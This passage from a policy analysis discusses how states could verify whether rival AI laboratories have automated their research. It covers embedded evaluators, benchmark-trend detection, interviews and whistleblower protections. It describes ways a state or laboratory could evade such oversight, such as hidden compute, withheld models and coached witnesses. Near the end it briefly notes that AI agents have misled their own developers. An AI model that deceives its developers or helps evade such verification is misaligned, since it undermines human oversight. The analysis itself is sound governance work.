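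The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the terms fall short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). That gap would matter for research automation because staff may use Slack to discuss who had an idea or why they approved it. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

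Independence is a problem at both companies because each chooses its own evaluators. Anthropic will also pay the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

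UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. Unlike METR, which Anthropic invited, bank inspectors work for a public authority with legal powers. Kwon and Casper draw a similar contrast with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data in real time. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legally requiring embedded evaluators, alongside speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

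The first major result suggests that good access may not settle how much AI is accelerating research. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later removed from its assessment of this acceleration had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. A rival's inspectors could therefore see the same records as their hosts and honestly disagree about what they meant.

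### Could a rival's inspector have the same access?

An AI company is unlikely to give a rival state's inspector a desk and a company laptop. Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR, an American nonprofit that builds no competing models. An inspector who reported to Beijing would pose a much greater espionage risk. Amodei's plan for pacing AI includes stronger protection against model theft, and IFP wants US intelligence agencies to do more to stop foreign spying on AI companies.

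China would have to make an even bigger change, because it would be giving American inspectors a continuing role inside its laboratories that it does not yet give its own experts. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that the rules give no independent evaluator such a role.

The Votkinsk arrangement is a more realistic model. A rival's inspectors could stay outside the laboratory's systems, receive the hourly roots and the list of jobs, and send questions to AI inspectors in the sealed computer. Domestic evaluators could work inside and add their signed findings to the log, so the company couldn't change them later without being noticed. The rival would still have reason to doubt evaluators the company had chosen. Giving both states a veto over their appointment, or recruiting them from third countries,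 might reduce that doubt.

A rival that only wants warning may not need to inspect logs. METR publishes its findings, so officials in Beijing can already read its assessment of how far AI has sped up Anthropic's research. But no current Chinese rule would give Washington a similar report on a Chinese laboratory.

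## Estimating research automation from the pace of AI progress

Without such a report, Washington would have to judge a Chinese laboratory by its products. Anyone can buy access to a released model and test it, so a government can measure a rival's progress without a treaty or an inspector. It can then estimate how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and attribute the rest to better methods. A sudden rise in the improvement attributed to better methods might mean AI agents have taken over much of the research.

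### Subtracting the extra computing power

Economists measure technical progress in much the same way, as the growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. For AI, the equation is

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Effective compute is the computation that a laboratory would have needed to build the same model with its old methods. Suppose a rival's new model would have taken 30 times as much computation as last year's model with the old methods. If the rival used only five times as much, better methods account for the remaining factor of six. Training compute for frontier models has grown roughly fivefold each year since 2020, according to the data site Globaia.

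Any error in the estimate of physical compute carries over to the estimate of how much the rival's methods improved. If the rival really used ten times as much compute, its methods improved only threefold. No reliable public figures exist for the training compute of the closed frontier models of 2026, so analysts would have to work from chip purchases and power supplies, which do not show how much compute went into any one model.

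Estimates of the normal rate of algorithmic progress also vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives a central estimate of about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds the smallest training run that has reached each level of capability and tracks how fast that minimum falls. It estimates that the minimum falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on how one averages the levels. This kind of progress should be faster than progress at the frontier, because a company that follows others can train on their models' answers. Companies may also tune later models more closely to the tests.

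*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three lower figures, all equivalent to halving the required computation every six to eight months. Of these, Epoch's figure concerns training, while the one from *The Price of Progress* (2025) is based on what companies charge for running their models.

A large error in the estimated normal rate would matter less if it stayed constant, because analysts could still detect a change in the rate, though only a large one. At the rates in the example, a normal year multiplies effective compute by 30, so a year at double the pace multiplies it by 30², or 900. If physical compute still grows fivefold, methods must improve 180-fold. A pace 30% above normal requires only a 17-fold improvement in methods, which is within Epoch's range for an ordinary year. Even a doubled pace would be hard to recognise if the rival had secretly increased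 its physical compute 20-fold instead of fivefold, because methods would then have improved only 45-fold.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

To estimate how much research AI agents are doing, the analysts must also infer how much labour it took to produce the better methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress requires methods to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which agrees with the calculation above. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so if only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that factor. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, she estimates that labour initially increased by a factor of four to nine. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so sustaining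 the faster pace might by now take about ten times the labour.

The squaring in the equation magnifies any error in the estimated pace. With the growth rates above, a pace of 1.3 times normal implies about 2.5 times the labour, a doubled pace implies 8.4 times, and a tripled pace implies 23 times. METR, which had seen Anthropic's internal data, would not have been surprised by any pace from 1.3 to 3 times normal in its assessment of the company. Outsiders with a wider range of plausible values could hardly tell a laboratory where agents help with coding from one where they do most of the research.

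### The index that outsiders can watch

A government can watch for a change in how fast test scores rise instead of estimating effective compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than fifty benchmarks into a single score for each model. It estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty using results from models that have taken several of the same tests. A model should score about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Analysts can therefore keep comparing models after the best ones have reached nearly perfect scores on the older tests.

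Epoch AI's scale for AI capabilities is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The rate is 14 points a year if measured from the first reasoning models in September 2024 instead.

How soon a change would stand out depends on how much scores normally vary around the trend. Epoch's table lists four successive record holders between September 2024 and April 2025: OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. Compared with a line rising 14 points a year through the middle of the group, their scores are 1.2 points below, 1.1 above, 0.9 below and 0.9 above, a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Epoch's 90% intervals for the individual scores extend about two points either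 way.

A margin of 2.5 points, about two standard deviations, would raise a false alarm for roughly one record in fifty. Four models are too few to rely on that figure, however. Globaia notes that earlier scores can also shift by a few points when Epoch recalculates the index with new models and tests. A margin of four points is therefore safer. The delay before a faster trend passes the margin is

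delay = margin / (normal rate × (speed-up − 1)).

| Pace of progress | Points a year | Delay with a 2.5-point margin | Delay with a 4-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% faster | 19.5 | 7 months | 11 months |
| 50% faster | 22.5 | 4 months | 6 months |
| Doubled | 30 | 2 months | 3 months |

These estimates of the delay assume that the pace changes overnight and that new models appear continuously. Epoch AI's method of detecting accelerations also assumes a single break in the trend, though Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more gradual. If the pace rose steadily from normal to double over a year, the scores would take about nine months to move four points above the trend. If a laboratory releases a new flagship model every four months, that could add almost four months to the delay.

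The lag between research and release may add the most to the time outsiders need to detect a speed-up. Suppose agents take over most of the invented laboratory's research on 1 January and the pace of progress immediately doubles. Their ideas go into large training runs that take about four months each, and the company then uses each new model internally for four months before selling it. Released models therefore reflect research that is eight months old, and the doubled pace takes about 11 months to lift them four points above the trend. By then the laboratory has done research that would have taken nearly two years at the old pace. If progress had sped up by only 30%, outsiders would need about 19 months to see the same four-point gap.

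Four months of internal use before release is plausible. METR's assessment covered Model 2, an Anthropic model that finished training in July 2026 and was still unreleased when METR published in early November.

### What outsiders could see in 2026

Anthropic's figures for 2026 provide a rare test, because outsiders can compare them with the public trend over the same months. According to figures that Globaia reproduces, the share of research tasks that Claude led rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, passing through 3%, 12%, 14% and 22%. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra topped the public index in September with a score of 166. That was 16 points above GPT-5, released 13 months earlier. The gain works out to about 15 points a year, which matches the old trend, so a government that followed only the index would have seen no acceleration.

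Anthropic's public account gave little warning of how much AI was speeding up its research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company reported in August that the speed-up was considerable but that AI had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version of that report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2x and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2x. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97x from one of the report's leading indicators.

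Anthropic's safety policy uses the factor of two as a threshold. According to Cotra, the company crosses it when progress reaches twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

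METR's larger assessment, published the same day in November, found an acceleration that the public trend had not shown. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. Unreleased models accounted for much of the increase. Zvi points out that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic gave when it released Haiku 5.5 because METR's includes newer internal models.

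An outside signal appeared in November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's public index. A trend of 15 points a year from GPT-5 would have given about 169, so the score beat the trend by more than the four-point margin. The signal came about 13 months after the acceleration that METR dates to October 2025. That delay is close to the 11 months in the invented case, but one model is little evidence, and the next recalculation of the index could change its score.

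The acceleration itself remains uncertain, even with inside access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. The 1.4 figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and then caught up, but it may be too low if the competitors' earlier models were more closely tuned to the tests. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

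Anthropic's index cannot be compared directly with Epoch's, because most of Anthropic's benchmarks are internal and few link the two sets of models, according to notes by hugobowne. A foreign government could not have reproduced METR's result by testing the public models more carefully, because it would have lacked both the private tests and the models that showed the acceleration most clearly.

Forecasters who had studied automation closely were surprised. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of reaching that pace by November below 4%. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt, whose equation Tadepalli uses, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explains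 the surprise in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that most of the research happens inside the laboratories, where outsiders cannot easily see how fast it is going.

### One jump or a feedback loop?

A rival would also want to know whether the pace of AI progress will keep increasing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether progress could accelerate without more computing power because better models do more of the research on their successors. He thinks METR's findings make this moderately more likely, but are much stronger evidence that full automation is near.

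*Scheme*, which Globaia cites, points out that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a loop does. It puts the real speed-up at 1.2 to 1.5 times if the jump came from one larger training run. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it had seen Anthropic's training figures, which a foreign government would not have.

The next year's scores should help to distinguish the two possibilities. If Anthropic merely keeps its present pace, 2027 will bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate, or 30 points on the index. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model suggests four to five years' worth, or 60 to 75 points. The difference would be obvious by the end of the year, even with a wide margin of error, but by then it would be too late for a government to negotiate before the loop took hold.

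### Other reasons for a jump

The pace has nearly doubled before without automated research. Epoch AI estimates that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and growth in the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, sped up by 40% that October. Both changes came around the time companies developed reasoning models and began using more reinforcement learning. Human researchers could find another equally productive method, and its effect on the scores would look like automation. An analyst might recognise such a discovery if several companies adopted it and sped up together.

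Distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one, can also produce a steep rise. If a Chinese laboratory ten points behind the American leader catches up in six months this way, it gains those ten points plus the 7.5 that the leader gains in the meantime. That is a rate of 35 points a year, more than twice the normal pace, without any automation. Once level with the leader, the laboratory should slow down, because it has no better model to copy. An acceleration that carries a laboratory past the leader is therefore much stronger evidence of automation than one that closes a gap. If Anthropic was behind in 2025, the same caution would have applied to it.

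Theft could have a similar effect on the scores. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI able to replace a company's human researchers, and perhaps the model itself. The victim would have an advantage in recognising the theft, because it could look for signs of a break-in and check whether the rival's model shared unusual features with its own.

Hidden computing power is harder to rule out, because a modest amount would be enough to explain faster progress. If 15 index points correspond to 30 times as much effective compute, one point corresponds to about 1.25 times and four points to about 2.5 times. A single training run 2.5 times as large as outsiders believed could look like three months of doubled progress. The invented laboratory could do this without an undeclared cluster. If it added the 40,000 chips that serve customers to its 25,000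 training chips, it would have 2.6 times as many chips for the run. Customers would notice if this lasted months, unless the laboratory had spare capacity elsewhere.

Withheld models distort the trend in public scores. The scores understate a company's progress while it keeps its best model private, then show several months of gains at once when it releases the model. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* suggests legitimate reasons for not releasing Model 2: it might be specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up competitors. If a company never releases its research models, this method may not detect the automation unless the company sells something those models helped to build.

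A verifying state could reduce some of these errors by testing models itself. It could keep a secret set of problems that no company has trained on, including messy research tasks as well as ones with a single correct answer. Secret tests would expose a model tuned to public benchmarks, but they would not show whether people or AI had found the methods behind a real improvement.

### What declared computing power would add

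A treaty could greatly improve the estimate, even if the inspected state declared nothing about its agents. If inspectors confirmed the size of each large training run, analysts could subtract its effect without guessing. A freeze on computing power would simplify the calculation further, because all remaining progress would have to come from better methods.

At the rates used above, better methods supply about 8 of the 15 points that the index normally gains each year. A laboratory under a freeze should therefore gain at most about 8 points a year, and probably fewer, because it could no longer increase its computing power for experiments. If agents then doubled the pace of improvement in methods, the index would rise by about 16 points a year. That is close to the trend before the treaty, so anyone who compared the two would miss that the laboratory had either automated its research or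 hidden some chips. The extra 8 points a year would exceed the four-point margin after about six months, plus the delay before release.

This test's weakness is its 8-point limit, which depends on the uncertain rate of algorithmic progress. If methods normally improve threefold a year, they account for about 6 of the 15 points. If they improve 16-fold, the lower of MIRI's figures, they account for about 9.5. An accused state could choose whichever estimate made it look innocent. The two states would do better to agree on a limit beforehand, preferably after measuring each other's progress for a year under verified computing budgets.

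### Prices, hiring and the pace of releases

Prices are useful evidence because companies publish them. *The Price of Progress* finds that, for frontier models, the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of about five to ten a year. Part of this fall came from competition and cheaper hardware. To remove those effects, the paper considers only open models, which many companies can host, and divides by the fall in hardware prices. After these adjustments, efficiency improved about threefold a year. If research agents were finding savings unusually fast, prices might fall faster too, provided the company passed the savings on. But a closed model's price could also fall because the company chose to sell it at a loss.

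Revenue and coding speed are other possible measures. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, use both to estimate when AI will take over programming, and prefer coding speed. They track how quickly AI's speed-up of engineers' work is growing and extrapolate that growth to full automation. The figures come from the companies, so a state could use this method to track a rival only if the rival's companies published such figures or an insider disclosed them.

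Code output has the same limitation and is also hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers work from the amount of code the company produces, and some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If coding takes half of researchers' time and the rest of their work is still necessary, Amdahl's law limits the gain in output to a doubling, however fast coding becomes. A larger rise would imply either that AI had also sped up the rest of the work or that researchers were producing code they once wouldn't have bothered to write.

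A state can observe a rival laboratory's hiring, publications and release dates without its cooperation, but changes in each have several ordinary explanations. A laboratory that stops advertising for junior engineers may be automating their work or running short of money. One that publishes fewer papers may have more to hide, or its government may be pressing it not to share its methods abroad. More frequent releases can mean faster research, but a company can also divide the same improvement among more versions, so benchmark points gained per year are a better measure than models released per year.

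Weak signs of automation change the odds very little. Suppose analysts start with a 10% chance that a laboratory has automated most of its research. They then see a fall in its job advertisements, which occurs in 60% of automated laboratories and 40% of others. The chance rises only to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.36), or about 14%. Three independent signs of the same strength would raise it to about 27%, but such signs are unlikely to be independent, because a company short of money may cut its hiring, publications and prices at once.

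## Interviews, whistleblowers and public sources

A laboratory's staff can settle questions that instruments and logs leave open. They usually know whether the laboratory stopped hiring because agents took over the work or because money ran short. If a log shows that a manager approved an agent's report within four minutes, colleagues often know whether the manager had spent an hour discussing the experiment the day before or approves everything unread. Staff may also have noticed people leaving for a project that nobody will describe, which could be the first sign of an undeclared second laboratory.

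Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new hardware, so Baker and colleagues think states could start them at short notice. Both rely on secrets being hard to keep when many people know them. It is unclear how well they would work against a state that told the secret to only a few loyal people and watched them closely.

### Interviewing a random sample

Suppose the invented laboratory declares 2,000 research staff. The inspectors first compare the staff list with payrolls, publications and public profiles, because the laboratory could leave off the people who know most. Each quarter, after the laboratory has committed to its figures, the two states draw 60 names at random for interviews. If 100 of the 2,000 know about a second project, the draw has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten know, the chance is 26%.

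People who know about the project may still say nothing. If each has a one in five chance of admitting to it or revealing it unintentionally, the chance of learning about it falls to 45% with 100 insiders and 6% with ten.

Employees can speak privately with inspectors only in a room that the host does not control. Baker and colleagues point out that encrypted messages do not protect an employee whose computer or home is under surveillance. They suggest that the company regularly send staff to a nearby building secured by the verifying state. All visits should last the same amount of time, so that nobody can tell who had something to report. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* also recommends regular meetings in person, because a state might physically stop its employees from contacting inspectors.

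Baker and colleagues also describe how an employee could check a secret declaration without showing it to the inspectors. The company loads the relevant entries onto a computer, and the employee reads them while a representative of each side supervises from where neither can see the screen. She then tells the inspectors whether the entries match what she knows. The two states agree on the questions in advance and exclude any about models, data or code. The company can later ask its employees whether the inspectors kept to those questions.

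Interview answers are most useful when inspectors can compare them with the log. Suppose the log lists a scientist as the designer of an experiment. The inspectors ask her which alternatives she considered and why she rejected them. A program in the sealed computer compares her answer with the session records and reports only whether the two agree. If she cannot explain the choice, an agent may have made it. But people also forget routine decisions, so the questions should cover only the past few weeks.

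Reprisals against interviewees are easier to detect than to prevent. If 5% of research staff normally leave each year, about three of any 60 people interviewed should leave in the following year. Ten departures would be unlikely to happen by chance, but this evidence would appear only after people had lost their jobs. Baker and colleagues suggest offering asylum to whistleblowers, which would help only those able to leave the country.

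### What happened in Iraq and South Africa

In November 2002, Security Council Resolution 1441 gave UN weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to question anyone in private, inside Iraq or abroad, and to take the person's family out of the country. But most of the Iraqi scientists they approached would not talk without a government official or a tape recorder in the room. By 7 March 2003, Hans Blix's team had asked 38 people for private interviews, and only ten had accepted the team's terms. Blix told the Security Council that it was difficult to rule out undue influence on interviews held inside Iraq.

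In March 2003, the United States cited the lack of private interviews as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, then invaded. American-led investigators later found no stockpiles. Many of the scientists probably had nothing to hide but were afraid of the Iraqi government. If frightened people refuse private interviews whether or not they have a secret, inspectors can learn almost nothing from a refusal. An honest state therefore benefits from making its employees feel safe enough to talk, because otherwise their denials will not help it.

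An earlier Iraqi case shows how valuable insiders can be and the risks they face. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run the country's weapons programmes. After he fled to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq handed over a large store of documents and admitted that it had loaded biological agents into bombs and missiles. Kamel also told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed its weapons stocks, and later searches largely confirmed this. He returned to Iraq in February 1996, and gunmen killed him within days.

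In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk disclosed that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. The government wanted inspectors to believe this, but it had destroyed many of the design documents, so the IAEA's inspectors needed former staff to explain what had happened. The inspectors compared these accounts with the enrichment plant's operating records and visited the programme's sites, including two test shafts in the Kalahari. They found nothing to suggest that the declaration was incomplete.

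Interviews worked in South Africa because the staff were free to talk and the inspectors had records to check their answers against. A government that had really slowed its automated research could also let its staff talk freely and share its records. If a government was hiding research, interviews would mainly force it to involve fewer people or prepare more of them to lie.

### From Rotblat to satellite images

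Inspectors can interview only people they know about. In 1993 the physicist and disarmament campaigner Joseph Rotblat proposed what he called societal verification, which would let anyone who saw a breach report it. Under his proposal, a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would require every state to pass a law making it the right and duty of its citizens to report violations to an international authority. A citizen who did so would be obeying national law, so the government could not call it treason.

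No nuclear power has adopted such a law, and those who reported without one were often severely punished. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona reactor, gave photographs and details of the country's nuclear weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed in the early 1990s that Moscow had developed new nerve agents while negotiating the ban on chemical weapons. The authorities arrested him but dropped the case in 1994. Both men had direct knowledge and revealed what years of outside observation had not established.

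Later work on societal verification relied less on the courage of individuals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, argued in 2014 that citizens could also contribute through social media and commercial satellite images. This approach has worked best for things too large to hide. In 2021, the researcher Decker Eveleth searched commercial images and found about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. Satellite images of a laboratory, however, would not show whether people or AI systems design its experiments.

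Public sources can sometimes reveal a secret project by what they omit. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. An analyst today might notice that twenty specialists in automated research have stopped publishing and removed their employer from their public profiles. Such silence is weaker evidence than it was in 1942, because AI companies already keep much of their research secret for commercial reasons, but it could still help inspectors decide whom to ask about.

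### What American law protects

An employee of an American laboratory has more protection than Vanunu did, but mainly for reports to American authorities. California's SB 53, as published by FindLaw, bars a company from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's transparency rules to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

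Before this law, AI employees often had little legal protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but the dangers that worried Kokotajlo and his colleagues were not yet illegal.

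SB 53 only partly closes that gap. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A court could read this to include everyone in information security, or only a small safety team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. The law does not cover contractors or outside evaluators. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, although the employee can also sue for damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* says it is unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

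A researcher who discovered that AI agents chose most of the experiments would have trouble showing that the law protects reporting it, because automation is not in itself a catastrophic risk. The law's special protections also apply only at companies that have started a training run of more than 10^26 operations. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI.

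Whistleblower protection is broader for reports of illegal conduct. LawAI notes that California protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the authorities, and that such breaches include misleading public statements about catastrophic risks. If Congress made it illegal to falsify a treaty declaration, this existing rule would probably protect anyone at a Californian laboratory who reported a false declaration to the US government.

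The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law, security lapses, or a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Whistleblowers who suffered reprisals could win reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups support the bill. IFP also wants Congress to protect whistleblowers as part of making automated research more transparent.

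The bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

Laguerre (2026), in *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available*, describes a confidential channel for AI workers to report unsafe conduct to New York's Attorney General. According to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*, the office can already act under laws on data security and computer hacking, and will be able to enforce the RAISE Act once it takes effect.

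### Europe, China and reports across borders

The European Union's AI Office opened an anonymous online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects employees, contractors and, as LawAI points out, family members. But it leaves national rules on classified information in place, so a government could keep a military AI project outside the directive's scope.

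In China, a researcher who told foreign inspectors about a secret laboratory could go to prison. Under the criminal code, illegally giving state secrets or intelligence to a foreign organisation normally carries five to ten years in prison, with life imprisonment or even death in the most serious cases. The state secrets law covers science and technology, and a revision in force since May 2024 tightened its rules on officials' travel and on what they may do after leaving their jobs. In 2025, DeepSeek reportedly held some employees' passports, which would prevent them from being interviewed abroad without the company's consent. China encourages insiders to report corporate violations to its own regulators, so in both countries the protected way to report is to one's own government.

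None of the American laws or bills above protects a report to a rival government or to a treaty's inspectors. The reportable problems listed in the federal bill include a lapse that might let a foreign entity acquire advanced AI. The bill protects only a "lawful act", which would exclude illegally handing over trade secrets. Another federal law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but it does not mention foreign officials. Stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison.

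The EU directive comes closer, since it protects a worker in France who reports to an EU institution in Brussels. But France belongs to the EU and helps make its laws, whereas the United States and China share no such institution.

A better precedent in human rights law is the 2002 Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, which lets UN experts visit prisons and interview people in private. No official may punish anyone for giving the experts information, "whether true or false". An AI treaty could copy this clause and, as Rotblat proposed, require each state to write it into national law. Neither the United States nor China has joined the protocol, so they would have to accept a rule for their most secret laboratories that they have not accepted for their prisons. The clause would also protect people only if their government kept its word, though arresting someone after an interview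 would be a breach that the other side could see.

### Fewer people to tell

How much protection is worth depends on how many people have something to report. If *n* insiders know of a breach and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, then

probability of at least one report = 1 − 0.99^*n*.

If each insider independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the probability of at least one report would be 99% with 500 insiders, 39% with 50 and 10% with ten. The 1% is only an illustration, as nobody has measured the real rate. Large AI projects have so far involved hundreds of people or more, which makes a report more likely. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

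Research automation could take a secret project from the top of that range to the bottom. If agents write the code, run the experiments and choose what to try next, a hidden laboratory that once needed 500 researchers might need ten people. More complete automation therefore makes a report less likely. Ten insiders would have a 39% chance of producing a report over five years, but automated research might already have made a large difference after six months, when the chance would be only about 5%.

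The formula also overstates the chance that someone in a large group will report, because insiders' decisions are not independent. They may share a belief in the project or fear the same security service. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, everyone is relatively free to talk and each insider has a 1.9% yearly chance of reporting. In the other, everyone is afraid and each has a 0.1% chance. The average is still 1%.

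| Insiders | Independent decisions | Shared fear or freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99% | 70% |
| 50 | 39% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |

Whistleblowing worked far less well against the Soviet biological weapons programme than in either column. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and continued after the Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning such weapons. If only 3,000 of them knew its purpose, a 1% rate would have produced about 30 reports a year. Western governments first got a detailed account from a senior scientist in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. A determined state can evidently push the rate far below 1%, although few Soviet scientists had a safe way to contact anyone abroad.

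Automation removes researchers faster than everyone else. Baker and colleagues list others who might know of an undeclared cluster, including construction and maintenance crews, chip and power suppliers, and finance staff. They could report the building even without knowing its purpose. But switching 10,000 declared chips from serving customers to running research agents involves no builders or suppliers, and perhaps only a few people who control the job scheduler. Insiders are therefore a better check on hidden sites than on hidden uses of declared sites.

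A small staff can also be a warning sign. If the invented laboratory's 2,000 researchers fell to 200 while it still ran 3,000 experiments a month, the number of experiments per researcher would rise from 1.5 to 15, and inspectors would have good reason to ask whether AI was designing them. This check works only at a declared laboratory, where inspectors can see the payroll. The company could also defeat the check by keeping its researchers and giving them other work.

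Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring companies to train AI agents that do engineering work to report violations and refuse to help with them. A state could remove the training, but it would need people to do this, and they might disclose it. Inspectors would also have to decide whether to believe an agent's report, which is hard when agents have misled their own developers.

### False reports, coached witnesses and spies

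Reports can also be false, because some staff make mistakes or hold grudges. If one in 500 of the laboratory's 2,000 research staff makes a false report each year, inspectors receive four. If 1% of the people who know about a breach report it each year, a breach known to 500 people would add about five true reports a year, but one known to ten people would add only one every ten years. Inspectors should therefore treat a report as a reason to check particular records or buildings, since it would rarely justify an accusation by itself.

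An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used the claim in its case for war in 2003. He admitted in 2011 that he had made it up. The claim was specific and technically plausible, but nobody had confirmed it independently.

Rewards could bring in more reports of both kinds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties their information leads to. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites three people who received $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at Merrill Lynch. Baker and colleagues propose paying only when inspectors can confirm the claim by other means. The money should come from a joint fund, because a payment from the rival state would look like a bribe for spying.

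Coaching is harder to recognise than invention because a coached witness may say mostly true things. Several people using the same unusual phrases would be a warning sign, although company lawyers often prepare honest witnesses too. Inspectors can ask about details no script is likely to cover, such as which experiment failed last week and who noticed, then compare the answers with the log. A coached group would have to agree on many small facts and make them fit records the laboratory had already committed to.

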